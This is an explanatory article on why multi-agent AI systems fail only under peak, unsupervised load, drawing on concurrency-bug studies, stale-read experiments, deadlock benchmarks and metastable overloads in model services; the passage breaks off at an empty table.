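# Diagnosing AI agent failures that appear only when many agents run at once without supervision

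## What is a failure that appears only at peak, unsupervised load?

A failure that appears only at peak, unsupervised load happens when many AI agents run at once and no person approves their steps or watches them live. The same system passes small tests while an engineer watches, and when the engineer reruns the failed job to find the cause, it often goes well. Programmers of operating systems, databases and spacecraft have dealt with similar problems for decades, and have names and some statistics for them. They use *fault* for a defect in a system, such as a missing check, and *failure* for the wrong behaviour it causes. A fault can remain in a system for years before anyone sees a failure.

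### Agents, orchestrators, workers

An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps. At each step, the model calls a tool (such as a web search or a command that edits a file), reads the result and chooses the next step. Tools let an agent change things outside the conversation. The AI company Anthropic describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition that the software developer Simon Willison quotes approvingly.

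An *orchestrator* splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. It can be an agent or an ordinary program. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a typical case, in which a lead agent analyses the user's question, works out a strategy and starts several sub-agents that search for information in parallel.

A *worker* is an agent that receives one part of the task from the orchestrator. Each worker has its own context window, the text that the model can use at once. This window contains what the orchestrator sent and what the worker has read since, but nothing about what the other workers are doing unless someone passes that on.

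*Fan-out* is the number of workers running at the same time. An orchestrator can run 50 subtasks in ten batches, with a fan-out of five, or all at once, with a fan-out of 50. The number of pairs of workers that could interfere with each other grows much faster than the fan-out. Two workers form one pair, five form ten, and 50 form 1,225.

*Shared state* is anything that several agents can read and change, such as files, a database or a message board. In *Position*, a paper on conflicts between agents, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from state that belongs to one agent, such as its context window, which other agents cannot alter directly. They expect fewer such conflicts where the agents' inputs do not overlap.

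### Fifty agents and one code base

Suppose an orchestrator gives 50 coding agents parts of one code base. Agent A reads a file of helper functions, finds one called `load_user`, and takes two minutes to write new code that calls it. Meanwhile, agent B, whose part is to tidy up the helper file, renames the function to `fetch_user` and updates every existing call to it. When A saves its work, the program breaks because the new code calls a function that no longer exists, even though both agents did their own jobs correctly. Yang and colleagues give a two-agent version of this example. Database engineers would call it a stale read, one of several kinds of conflict between programs that run at the same time.

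Whether the program breaks depends on the *interleaving*, the order in which the agents' steps happen to mix. If A saves before B starts, B finds the new call and corrects it with the others. If A reads the file after the rename, A uses the new name. The program breaks only when the rename falls between A's read and A's save. This interval, the *read-to-write window*, is long with language models. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes, while a tool call takes milliseconds, so other agents can change the shared files more than once before the first agent acts.

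A small or supervised test can easily miss this. With two agents, there may be no rename during the critical two minutes, and an engineer who approves each edit may notice the mismatch or slow B down enough to prevent it.

### Three conditions that change together

Peak, unsupervised load combines three changes that usually happen at once when a team moves from a test to a full run. More agents run, the services they share (such as the model provider's servers or the machine that runs the tests) are busier, and nobody approves the agents' steps. A failure under these conditions therefore has at least three candidate causes, any of which could have produced the broken program in the example. Two agents may have collided over the renamed function. The test machine may have been so slow that A gave up waiting and saved untested code. Or A may have proposed the same bad edit that it proposes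 in small tests, where a person rejects it.

Chance could also explain such a failure, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of calling a nonexistent function in any run, regardless of load or supervision. If the agents are independent, the error will appear in about 2 per cent of runs with two agents and about 40 per cent of runs with fifty. An engineer would see the failure mostly in large runs, even though the agents themselves had not changed.

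An experiment on conventional software suggests how different the failures under this one label can be. Cavezza, Pietrantuono and colleagues, in *Reproducibility of environment-dependent software failures*, took seven hard-to-reproduce failures of the database server MySQL and varied three conditions separately: how much memory the server occupied, how busy the disk was, and whether simulated users were sending requests at the same time. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 80 runs per failure. One failure occurred in 38 of the 40 runs with simultaneous requests and in 30 of the 40 without them, while disk activity made no clear difference. Another occurred in all 40 runs with a busy disk and in 32 of the 40 with a quiet one, while simultaneous requests made no clear difference. Both would have looked like failures "under heavy load". Seven failures are too few to support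 a general rule, and two of them never occurred in any run, so the experiment left out some condition that mattered.

### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

The standard vocabulary for elusive faults goes back to Jim Gray of Tandem Computers, whose *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) divided software faults into two kinds. A *Bohrbug* is solid, like Niels Bohr's model of the atom. The failure returns on every retry, and standard techniques find the fault easily. A *Heisenbug*, named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to go away when a programmer looks for it and can escape a search for years.

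Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs. Design reviews, testing and months of use expose the faults that cause a failure every time. The remaining faults cause failures only in unusual circumstances, such as a temporary hardware error, a full disk, or a race condition, where the result depends on which of two processes reaches the same data first. If the operator resets the program and repeats the operation, the circumstances will be slightly different, so the operation will probably succeed.

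To test the idea, Gray went through the error logs of the spooler, the program that queues print jobs, on several dozen Tandem systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a twin process tried the operation again. If the twin failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. That happened in one of the 132 cases. Gray also cited a study of the operating system MVS, in which recovery routines kept the system running 76 per cent of the time. The spooler result concerns only one component of one manufacturer's system, and Gray admitted the effect was difficult to quantify.

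Gray's word "Heisenbug" covered two different properties, since a fault that does not return on a retry does not necessarily react to observation. The reliability researchers Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi later separated the two. According to Cavezza and colleagues, Grottke and Trivedi noted that "Heisenbug" had originally meant a fault that changes its behaviour when someone probes it, and they introduced *Mandelbug*, after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, as the broader term. *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in the Linux Operating System* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) defines a Bohrbug as a fault that anyone can reproduce consistently under well-defined conditions. It defines a Mandelbug as a fault that is hard to reproduce because the conditions that activate it, or the path from the first internal error to the visible failure, are complex. A Heisenbug in the strict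 sense is a type of Mandelbug that disappears or changes when one tries to observe it, for example because the measuring instruments alter the system's timing (the *probe effect*).

The complexity can come from a delay between the error and the failure, from other software or hardware on the same system, from the timing of operations, or from their order. The renamed function involves all four. The program may break an hour after the rename, when somebody first runs it. The rename comes from another agent and must happen within a particular two minutes, after A reads and before A saves. Testing A or B alone would find no defect, because the fault is in the arrangement that lets A save without checking whether the helper file has changed. The failure doesn't require randomness, since the same steps in the same order break the program every time.

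### How common are Mandelbugs?

Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified the faults that had come to light in the on-board software of 18 missions of NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Xiao and colleagues did the same for Linux. They read 5,741 reports, discarded those that did not describe real bugs, and sorted the remaining 4,378. Their paper sets the Linux result beside the space-mission figures and earlier counts for other systems:

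| Software | Bohrbugs | Mandelbugs |
|---|---|---|
| Space missions, on-board software | 61.4% | 36.5% |
| Linux kernel | 55.8% | 36.4% |
| MySQL database | 56.6% | 38% |
| Android operating system | 65.2% | 31.4% |

The rows do not add up to 100 per cent; in the Linux study the remainder is reports with too little information to classify. A Mandelbug share of about a third is common but not universal. The same comparison gives 81.1 per cent Bohrbugs for the Apache web server and 92.5 per cent for the web-services software Axis. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, instead sorted one product's bugs by the kind of event that triggered them and arrived at roughly 20 to 40 per cent Mandelbugs.

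These shares are far from Gray's 131 in 132, partly because the studies counted different things. Gray counted faults in the logs of a running program, where one defect can appear repeatedly, and classified them by whether a second attempt worked. The later studies classified bug reports. The Linux study also included only reports that developers had closed with a code change, which probably makes its Mandelbug share too low, since a fault that nobody can reproduce is less likely to be fixed.

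The trend over time is a harder test of Gray's reasoning. If Bohrbugs get fixed as people use the software, the share of Mandelbugs should rise as it matures. The share seemed to fall in Chillarege's product, though Chillarege warns against generalising from one case. It also fell slowly in Linux as a whole, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the steady arrival of new features that bring new Bohrbugs. But it rose in Linux version 2.6.27, which the developers maintained for an unusually long time. Gray's argument seems to hold better for software that stays much the same than for software that keeps changing.

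None of these figures comes from AI agents. The classification also assumes that a program behaves the same way whenever its inputs and environment are the same. A language model may not, so a failure that doesn't recur could come from a collision between agents or from random variation in one agent's output.

### Why a retry seems to cure the fault

Suppose the orchestrator notices the broken call and restarts agent A. A reads the helper file again, finds `fetch_user`, and writes code that works. The retry succeeds because the rename is already finished and can no longer conflict with A's work. The underlying fault hasn't been fixed, so the next pair of agents can collide in the same way.

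Tandem's operating system ran each critical program as a pair, with a backup on a second processor that took over when the first one stopped. Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, examined 200 reports of processor failures from 1991. In 138 of the 169 software failures they could assess, only one processor stopped and the system carried on, although the backup was running the same code. In 29 per cent of those 138 cases, the backup repeated the task that had failed and the fault did not recur, for reasons that included a different state of memory, different timing and race conditions. In another 20 per cent, the backup never had to repeat the task, so survival alone does not prove that a retry worked.

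One of their cases resembles a failure at peak load. A process requested memory while its processor was so busy that none was free. A programming mistake made the memory-management routine report success anyway, so the process used an invalid address and the processor halted. The backup, which had the same mistake in its code, then apparently served the same request without trouble. Lee and Iyer's best guess is that the second processor had memory to spare.

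Retrying does not help when the condition that triggered the failure persists. In 17 of the 21 cases where the backup also failed and the analysts knew why, the same fault had stopped both processors. But retrying remains a sensible way to keep a service running when the fault depends on passing circumstances. In *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance*, Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez (2024) report that retrying, rebooting and switching to an identical copy are used successfully, and give examples from IBM and Avaya.

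Recovering from a failure can leave too little evidence to diagnose it. Analysts could not find the cause of 26 failures in the Tandem data, all of which the system had survived. Operators usually saved a copy of memory only from the processor that had halted, so an analyst could not compare it with the processor on which the same task had succeeded. Experienced Tandem engineers also told Lee and Iyer that about 80 per cent of software failures went unreported, and that most of these had stopped only a single processor. An orchestrator that restarts failed workers and keeps only their final results would lose the same kind of evidence. Its records would show a finished task, but not that agent A had called a function that agent B had renamed.

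## How do agents working at the same time spoil each other's work?

The collision over `load_user` is a *concurrency bug*, a fault that does harm only when the steps of two or more activities mix in certain orders. Two catalogues of such bugs cover settings that resemble a team of agents. One covers threads, which are sequences of steps that a program runs side by side and that share one machine's memory, much as agents share a code base. The other covers separate machines that send each other messages, as an orchestrator and its workers do.

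### Bugs between threads

Lu, Park and colleagues (*Learning from Mistakes*, 2008) studied 105 concurrency bugs from the database MySQL, the web server Apache, the browser suite Mozilla and the office suite OpenOffice. They searched the projects' bug reports for words such as "race" and "deadlock", picked about 500 reports that explained the cause clearly, and kept the bugs that came from a wrong assumption about simultaneous execution. For each bug, they worked out the smallest set of steps whose order guarantees the failure.

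Thirty-one of the bugs were *deadlocks*, in which threads wait for each other in a circle and none can continue. (In seven of these, a single thread was waiting for something it already held.) Of the other 74 bugs, 72, or 97 per cent, belonged to one or both of two types:

- In an *atomicity violation* (51 bugs), the programmer assumes that a group of steps will run without interruption, but nothing enforces this. In MySQL, one thread checked that a piece of data existed and then used it, while another thread could delete it between the check and the use.
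- In an *order violation* (24 bugs), the programmer assumes that one step always comes before another, but nothing enforces this either. In Mozilla, a new thread could read a variable before the thread that had started it had filled the variable in.

One of the two exceptions was caused by heavy load. MySQL had a monitor that deliberately crashed the server if any thread had waited too long for a lock, on the assumption that the server had hung. With 2,048 worker threads, long waits were normal, so the server kept crashing. The developers fixed this by limiting the number of threads.

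In 101 of the 105 cases (96 per cent), the failure needed no more than two threads, and a particular order of their steps guaranteed it. Lu and colleagues explain that such bugs commonly appear under heavy load because a busy machine has more competition for resources and switches between threads more often, which makes the harmful order between two particular threads more likely. Similarly, a failure that an engineer has seen only with fifty agents may need just two, so it makes sense to test agents in pairs.

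The fixes were more complicated than the bugs. Developers fixed only 20 of the 74 non-deadlock bugs by adding or changing locks, partly because a lock can stop two steps from running at the same time but can't control which runs first. For 17 of the 57 Mozilla bugs, they released at least one faulty patch before the correct one. Six of the 23 faulty patches only made the original failure rarer. Such a patch is easy to mistake for a complete fix if the failure already appeared in just a few runs.

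All these bugs came from reports with a clear explanation and a fix. Bugs that need many threads or a long chain of steps are harder to explain and fix, so the study may make concurrency bugs look simpler than they are. Lu and colleagues warn against applying their results to all concurrent programs.

### Bugs between machines

*Unearthing Concurrency and Scalability Bugs in Cloud-Scale Distributed Systems* (Leesatapornwongsa, 2017) presents TaxDC, a taxonomy of 104 bugs first published as a conference paper in 2016. The bugs come from the databases Cassandra and HBase, the synchronisation service ZooKeeper, and Hadoop MapReduce. MapReduce is the closest of the four to an orchestrator with workers, since it splits a large computation into tasks and hands them to many machines.

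A message that arrived too early, too late or in the middle of something else triggered 64 per cent of the bugs. A crash or reboot at a bad moment triggered another 32 per cent, and the remaining 4 per cent needed both. A single untimely event was enough in 92 per cent of cases. A review of the study, *[Paper review] TaxDC*, suggests that one message can be enough because a disagreement between two machines about the state of the system becomes a bug only when they communicate.

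Getting the system into the vulnerable state was often more complicated. In 63 per cent of the bugs, some component had to fail, for example through a crash, a timeout or a disk error, even if the exact moment didn't matter. A test in which no component fails would miss all of these bugs.

Two of the MapReduce bugs could easily have counterparts among agents. In one, a machine sent a worker an order to start a task, and another machine soon sent an order to abandon it. The second order arrived first, and the worker ignored it because it had no such task yet. In the other bug, an order to stop reached a worker while it was saving its results. When the system later retried the task, the new attempt failed because the storage still held a record of the half-finished save.

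Leesatapornwongsa also recorded the first sign of each bug. In 47 per cent of cases, it was corrupted data, a missing reply or a process that waited forever, with no error message. At least 46 per cent of the bugs were found in systems already in use, and 10 per cent through failed unit tests. The reports don't show how the rest were found.

In TaxDC, order violations outnumbered atomicity violations by about two to one, the reverse of the ratio in multithreaded programs. The ratio varied by system, and atomicity violations were more common in ZooKeeper, so Leesatapornwongsa cautions against generalising. Still, the contrast suggests looking first for interrupted sequences when agents work together through shared files, and for events in the wrong order when they work together through messages, because those failures are probably the more common ones in each case.

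### How the types apply to agents

Yang and colleagues describe several collisions between agents besides the renamed function. The table adds deadlock and sorts them by Lu and colleagues' definitions.

| Collision | What happens | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Stale read | A reads a file, B changes it, and A acts on the old version | Atomicity violation |
| Lost update | A and B read the same file, change different parts and each save the whole file, so the later save erases the earlier change | Atomicity violation |
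| Late correction | A sends out a plan, B corrects it, and C starts work before the correction arrives | Order violation |
| Deadlock | A holds a file that B needs, B holds one that A needs, and both wait | Deadlock |

A stale read often causes a visible error, such as a call to a function that no longer exists. A lost update can be harder to notice. If A makes one function faster, B fixes a bug in another, and A's save then erases B's fix, the program still runs and both agents have reported success.

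Yang and colleagues treat a late correction as a conflict over shared state, even though no file is shared, because other agents can write to C's inbox. In effect, C reads the inbox, and B then changes it before C acts.

### How many conflicts to expect

A simple model shows how quickly stale reads can multiply. Suppose *n* agents work on *m* files. Each agent writes *r* times a minute, to a file chosen at random, and its read-to-write window lasts *w* minutes. The other *n* − 1 agents together write (*n* − 1)*r* times a minute, and one in *m* of these writes hits the file that our agent has just read. During the window, the expected number of such writes is therefore (*n* − 1)*rw*/*m*. If they arrive independently and at random moments, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no event at all is e raised to minus the expected number. The chance that the read goes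 stale is then

1 − exp(−(*n* − 1)*rw*/*m*).

Suppose a code base has 2,000 files. Each agent carries out ten operations, one every four minutes (*r* = 0.25), with two minutes between reading and saving in each operation (*w* = 2).

| Agents | Chance that one read goes stale | Operations per run | Expected stale reads per run | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025% | 20 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
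| 5 | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 200 | 0.95 | 61% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 500 | 6.1 | 99.8% |

Ten times as many agents produce about 120 times as many stale reads, because there are more operations and each can conflict with more of the others. A team testing with five agents would see a conflict in one run out of twenty, and might mistake it for a bad answer from the model. With fifty agents, nearly every run would contain several conflicts.

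The long window matters as much as the number of agents. If each operation took 50 milliseconds instead of two minutes, as it might in an ordinary program, fifty agents would expect one stale read in roughly 400 runs. An arrangement of files that has worked for years with conventional programs can therefore fail with agents. Yang and colleagues likewise point out that a faster model shortens the window and so reduces the chance of a conflict.

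Among other simplifications, the model assumes that work is spread evenly over the files, but in real systems some files are used far more than others. If one read in ten and one write in ten went to the same helper file, runs with five agents would average about 0.95 stale reads and runs with fifty about 51. Most five-agent tests would reveal the problem. Conflicts spread thinly over many files are the most likely to stay hidden until peak load.

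Other assumptions affect the result. An agent usually reads several files before it writes, which raises the risk, but an orchestrator can lower it by giving each worker its own directory. The window may also lengthen as the number of agents grows, if the model provider's servers slow down. The formula also counts stale reads that make no difference to the agent's work.

### Stale reads in experiments

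Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* *Systems*, gives exact definitions of four anomalies and tests for them with an automatic detector:

- *Stale-generation* is a stale read in which the new value differs from the old one. If A is the reader and B the other agent, the times satisfy read(A) < write(B) < write(A).
- In a *phantom-tool* anomaly, an agent decides to use a tool that somebody removes before the agent calls it.
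- In a *causal-cascade*, an agent builds on a result that the system later withdraws, but the agent's own work stays in place.
- In *tool-effect reordering*, an agent issues several tool calls in one order and their effects occur in another.

Khan presents these as related to anomalies that database researchers already knew. The setting differs in that an agent takes a long time between reading data and writing it, its set of tools can change in the meantime, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

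In the first experiment, agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o did three kinds of job, in 100 sessions each. Stale generation occurred in 1 per cent of sessions when a planner finished before an executor began, 35 per cent when three agents passed a support ticket along, and 100 per cent when an editor and a reviewer worked on one document. Khan had designed the first job to avoid conflicts and the last to guarantee them, so these rates mainly show that the detector can distinguish between the jobs.

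A second experiment used six scenarios based on published examples for LangGraph and AutoGen, two toolkits for building agent systems. Stale-generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions in the scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions in the five scenarios without one. The zeros are unsurprising because stale-generation requires shared state by definition, but the 90 came from an ordinary design that nobody had built to fail. The agents in this experiment also took turns. A stale read doesn't require two agents to be active at the same instant, because an agent can read something in one turn and act on it in a later one.

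Khan also tested whether the stale reads mattered by giving an agent the same task with the old value and with the new one, then comparing its decisions. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases. The decision of an engineer who could also read the original ticket changed in 18 of 33 cases, and that of an editor who was writing a new text anyway did not change in any of 100. In the editing job as a whole, about 30 per cent of the stale reads affected a decision. If that share held for the fifty coding agents above, about two of their 6.1 stale reads would affect a decision.

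In all these cases the agent had read an entry before anyone had written to it. The reviewer, for example, had looked at the document before there was anything to review. By Lu and colleagues' definitions this is an order violation, so the remedy would be to make the reviewer wait for the editor.

### Faults in published agent software

Khan reproduced three faults in software that other people had released. The first was in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application. A to-do list appeared on the screen during a run and vanished when the run ended. A later step had sent an update with an empty list, and LangGraph, which deer-flow runs on, replaced the full list with it. A rule for merging the two versions prevented the loss. But that rule clashed with another component that defined the same list differently, and removing the rule brought the loss back.

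Khan's reconstruction loses the list on every run. It uses no language model, and the loss doesn't depend on timing. Gray calls a repeatable fault like this a Bohrbug. A small test would reveal it if someone checked the list at the end, so not every fault in shared state needs peak load to appear.

Letta lets several agents share a block of memory. Khan asked four Letta agents at the same moment to read a shared plan and add their next step to it. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error message. The other six survived, an average of one per round, as would happen if each save overwrote what the other agents had just added. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section.

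The third fault can occur with only one agent. When a model makes several tool calls in one turn, ToolNode, a standard LangGraph component, starts them all at once. Khan gave models five tools for launching a database, from creating it to opening it to live traffic, and simulated how long each tool would take. GPT-4o mini called several tools at once in all 30 trials, and in 22 of them the effects occurred in the wrong order. Sometimes the system sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 called one tool at a time in all 60 trials and never had the problem.

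The conversation record did not show this. In all 33 turns with several calls, ToolNode returned the results in the order of the requests, regardless of the order in which the effects occurred. When Khan made the simulated tools equally fast, the effects also occurred in order, so a test that replaced the real tools with quick, uniform stand-ins would pass without exposing the problem.

Nobody knows how often such faults occur in working systems. Khan searched GitHub for the error that LangGraph shows when two parallel steps write to the same entry, and found reports of it in 34 projects by other developers. The reports show that developers run into the problem, but not how often, and a search for error messages can't find updates that are lost without one.

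### Deadlock among identical agents

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested agents on the dining philosophers problem, a deadlock puzzle from the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, no forks remain and everybody waits. At each step, an agent could take the left or right fork, put down what it held, or wait. The table gives the share of games that ended in deadlock, based on 20 or 30 games per entry.

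| Agents | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0% |

The figures are rough because there were so few games, and GPT-5.2's result is statistically compatible with the random player's. The models also date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the random player's low rate suggests a cause that would persist in more capable models. Five copies of one model in identical positions tend to make the same choice at the same moment, and in this game identical choices produce the deadlock. Workers in a fan-out also often run on the same model with nearly the same instructions, so their actions may coincide more often than the formula for stale reads assumes.

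The results for Claude and Grok when the agents took turns have a different explanation. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that Claude's agents waited in about 36 per cent of their actions, against 11 per cent for Gemini's. They often reached the 30-step limit, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. When all the agents act at once, the benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put a fork down.

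Small changes to the rules removed most of the deadlocks for Gemini, the model with the highest deadlock rate. Telling even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to reach for the left cut the rate from 90 per cent to zero. Telling agents to wait at random before reaching for a fork had the same effect. Three rounds of messages before each action also eliminated deadlock, but a single round left the rate at 86.7 per cent. After one round, each agent has seen the others' messages and can still change its own action, but it can't tell them about the change before acting. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that one round is too few for the agents to settle on different moves.

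Ten agents deadlocked far less often than five, so failures do not always increase with the number of agents. Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90 to 10 per cent, Llama's from 76.7 to 16.7, and the random player's from 13.3 to zero. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that deadlock occurs when every agent holds exactly one fork, and that agents at a larger table are less likely to reach this arrangement because it is only one of many possible.

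This probably doesn't carry over to fifty agents in one code base. Each new philosopher brings another fork and competes with only two neighbours, whereas each new coding agent competes with all the others for the same files. A deadlock between coding agents can also involve only part of the team. In Lu and colleagues' sample, 30 of the 31 deadlocks involved at most two resources. If two agents each lock a file the other needs, they will be stuck whatever the other 48 do, and a larger team contains more pairs that could deadlock this way.

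### What prevention costs

Databases have two classic defences against stale reads and lost updates. With *locking*, an agent reserves a file before reading it, and the others wait until it has finished. With *validation*, agents work without waiting for each other, but before an agent saves its work, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If so, the system rejects the work and the agent has to start again.

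Yang and colleagues point out that locking and validation both waste more time when agents take long between reading a file and writing to it. If fifty agents each needed the helper file for two minutes, a lock would make them take turns, and the last would finish after 100 minutes. Validation avoids the queue but may discard minutes of an agent's reasoning.

Khan's measurements suggest that validation adds a moderate amount to the cost. In one of the three jobs, it used about 8 per cent more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), and Khan could not establish an increase in the others. Locking raised the bill much more in the support-ticket job, by 62 per cent with GPT-4o and by 124 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, with up to 16 agents competing for the same entries, the extra token use from validation rose in proportion to the share of rejected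 work. Each rejection required roughly one extra answer from the model, so if the system rejected half of the attempts, token use would rise by about 54 per cent.

The lower figures don't account for discarded work. In every session of the editing job, both methods threw out the reviewer's contribution after the model had produced it. This kept a stale review out of the document but left the document with no review. One version of validation also checked only agents that saved something. In 3 of 100 support-ticket sessions, it missed an agent that read an old version of the ticket and passed its conclusion straight to the next agent without saving anything.

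Another option is to give each agent its own copy of the code and combine the copies at the end. Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, a system by Geng and Neubig that does this and checks the combined result. CAID scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent for a single agent and 55.5 per cent for a team sharing one workspace. If those differences hold up, the team sharing a workspace did slightly worse than a single agent.

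Separate copies of the code would not by themselves have prevented the broken call to `load_user`. Agent A added the call in a different place from agent B's changes, and the version-control program Git compares only text, so it would usually merge the two agents' work without reporting a conflict. Only a test that runs the new code, or a tool that checks function names, would find the broken call. Actions outside the code base, such as sending an email or making a payment, have to be checked before the agent acts, because comparing the agents' work afterward can't undo them.

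### Are most coordination failures concurrency bugs?

Yang and colleagues argue that researchers often mistake concurrency bugs for poor communication. In Silo-Bench, a benchmark for teams of agents, premature submissions (37.2 per cent) and failures to reach agreement (29.9 per cent) together made up 67.1 per cent of failures. Yang and colleagues attribute the premature submissions to missing barriers, which are points where every agent must wait until all have finished a stage. They attribute the disagreements to conflicting states that arose at the same time. Similarly, they trace "inter-agent misalignment", which accounts for 36.9 per cent of failures in MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, to stale reads and inconsistent state.

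Khan disagrees about MAST and regards its categories as a different class of failure. They include repeated steps and actions that don't match an agent's stated reasoning. To check, Khan tried to convert the public MAST data into a form that the detector could read, but could convert only 600 of the 1,242 traces. The detector found no case of stale-generation in those 600, so the true rate for traces like these is very likely below 0.61 per cent. Few of them even contained an entry that one agent read and another could change.

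Khan's evidence is more direct, since it comes from individual traces, while Yang and colleagues assign one cause to a whole category. But more than half of the traces are missing from Khan's count, mostly because the converter couldn't read their format. The converter also built its records from tool calls, so the detector would have missed an agent that acted before a correction reached its inbox. Yang and colleagues would count that as a concurrency bug, so part of the disagreement is about whether messages are shared state.

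That still doesn't justify attributing all misalignment to concurrency. If an agent misunderstands a message that arrived on time, a barrier or a lock won't help, and the agent would probably make the same mistake if the agents worked one at a time. A premature submission is also ambiguous, because the agent may have had no signal to wait or may have ignored one. The 67.1 per cent is better read as the share of Silo-Bench failures in which concurrency might have played a part. Yang and colleagues criticize current benchmarks for reporting overall success rates, which don't distinguish conflicts over shared state from a lack of ability.

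## How do overloaded services make agents fail?

Agents that never touch the same file can still make each other fail, because they usually depend on the same model service. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 11 Claude Code agents shared one account key and one network proxy while writing scripts to demonstrate security flaws. Eight finished, two stopped when their connections dropped, and one stopped on a "502" error, which means an intermediate server got no valid reply. The three that stopped had each already used about 45,000 tokens. An agent that stops midway also loses the context it has built up and may leave half-finished changes in the files.

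Agyemang and colleagues say the service had enough capacity to serve all 11 agents one after another. They believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures, but they don't report trying it.

### Request limits and dropped connections

Model providers limit how many requests and tokens a customer may send per minute, and often how many connections may be open at once. Agyemang and colleagues built a simulated service that accepted 50 requests a minute. They ran agents against it directly and then through HiveMind, a program that sits between the agents and the service. HiveMind delays requests when too many are in progress or the per-minute limit is close, and retries those that fail.

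| Agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 0% |

The jump from no failures to all failures is partly a product of the simulation. A simulated agent stops for good at its first unrecoverable error, so a service that is slightly too busy can stop the whole team. Real software often tolerates more errors. For example, OpenAI's Python library retries a failed request twice by default (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Cancellation Is Not Enough*). A real team would probably lose agents more gradually, as in the original run. Some services also queue excess requests instead of rejecting them, which is why ten agents using two local model servers all finished without HiveMind.

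Agyemang and colleagues switched off parts of HiveMind in a simulation of the 11-agent run to find out which part mattered most. No agent failed with everything on. Seven of the 11 failed without retries, and nine failed with only the limit on simultaneous requests. Removing that limit while keeping the other parts made no difference.

These results are weaker evidence about overload than they appear, because the simulated service also returned random errors for 13 per cent of requests, however many agents were running. Even running alone, an agent that made ten requests without retrying would complete all ten only 25 per cent of the time (0.87 to the tenth power). With up to four attempts per request, it would succeed 99.7 per cent of the time. Retries were therefore bound to matter in this test, and a limit on simultaneous requests couldn't have prevented the random errors. The numbers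 are also rough, since the full system lost no agents here but lost 18 per cent of them in the same scenario in the main comparison.

Retrying can also backfire when each agent does it independently. If the service rejects ten requests at the same moment and every agent waits exactly one second, all ten requests arrive together again. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in model services, includes a simulation of 100 agents that switch at once to a backup provider limited to 15 requests a minute. Even if the requests were perfectly spaced, the provider would take almost seven minutes to accept one from each agent. If all 100 agents retried every second, they would send up to 6,000 requests a minute. The usual remedy is for each agent to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, which spreads out the requests.

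### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded long after the original problem has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave this pattern its name. A *metastable failure* begins with a trigger, such as a burst of requests, and continues because the overload produces more load or reduces the system's capacity. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, illustrate it with a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700:

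1. Another job on the same machines cuts the service's capacity to 600. Unanswered requests pile up at a rate of 100 a second, and waiting times grow.
2. Waiting times pass the limit after which clients give up. The clients send their requests again, and the load doubles to 1,400.
3. The other job ends and capacity returns to 1,000. The load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep sending them again.

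The service is now fully busy, largely with requests whose senders have stopped waiting. It handled the same 700 original requests easily before the disturbance, so an engineer needs to know what happened earlier, as well as the current demand, to explain the failure.

Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in more than 600 public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures. Companies publish such reports mainly for serious incidents, so the survey can't show how common milder cases are.

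*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) looks for the root cause in cycles between components that are each stable on their own. Huang and colleagues also emphasise that the root cause is not a particular bug or broken machine. Testing the clients and the service separately would therefore miss it, just as testing agents A and B separately would miss the problem with `load_user`.

Zhang and Wang produced this kind of failure in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running on one graphics processor (GPU). Requests arrived at 60 per cent of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 270 per cent. Clients gave up on a request after 120 seconds and, if retries were on, tried up to four times in all. Some runs also used cancellation, which tells the server to drop a request when its client gives up. The table shows what happened to requests sent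 to the model Qwen2.5-7B in the 12 minutes after the burst.

| Retries | Cancellation | Requests answered | Recovery after the burst |
|---|---|---|---|
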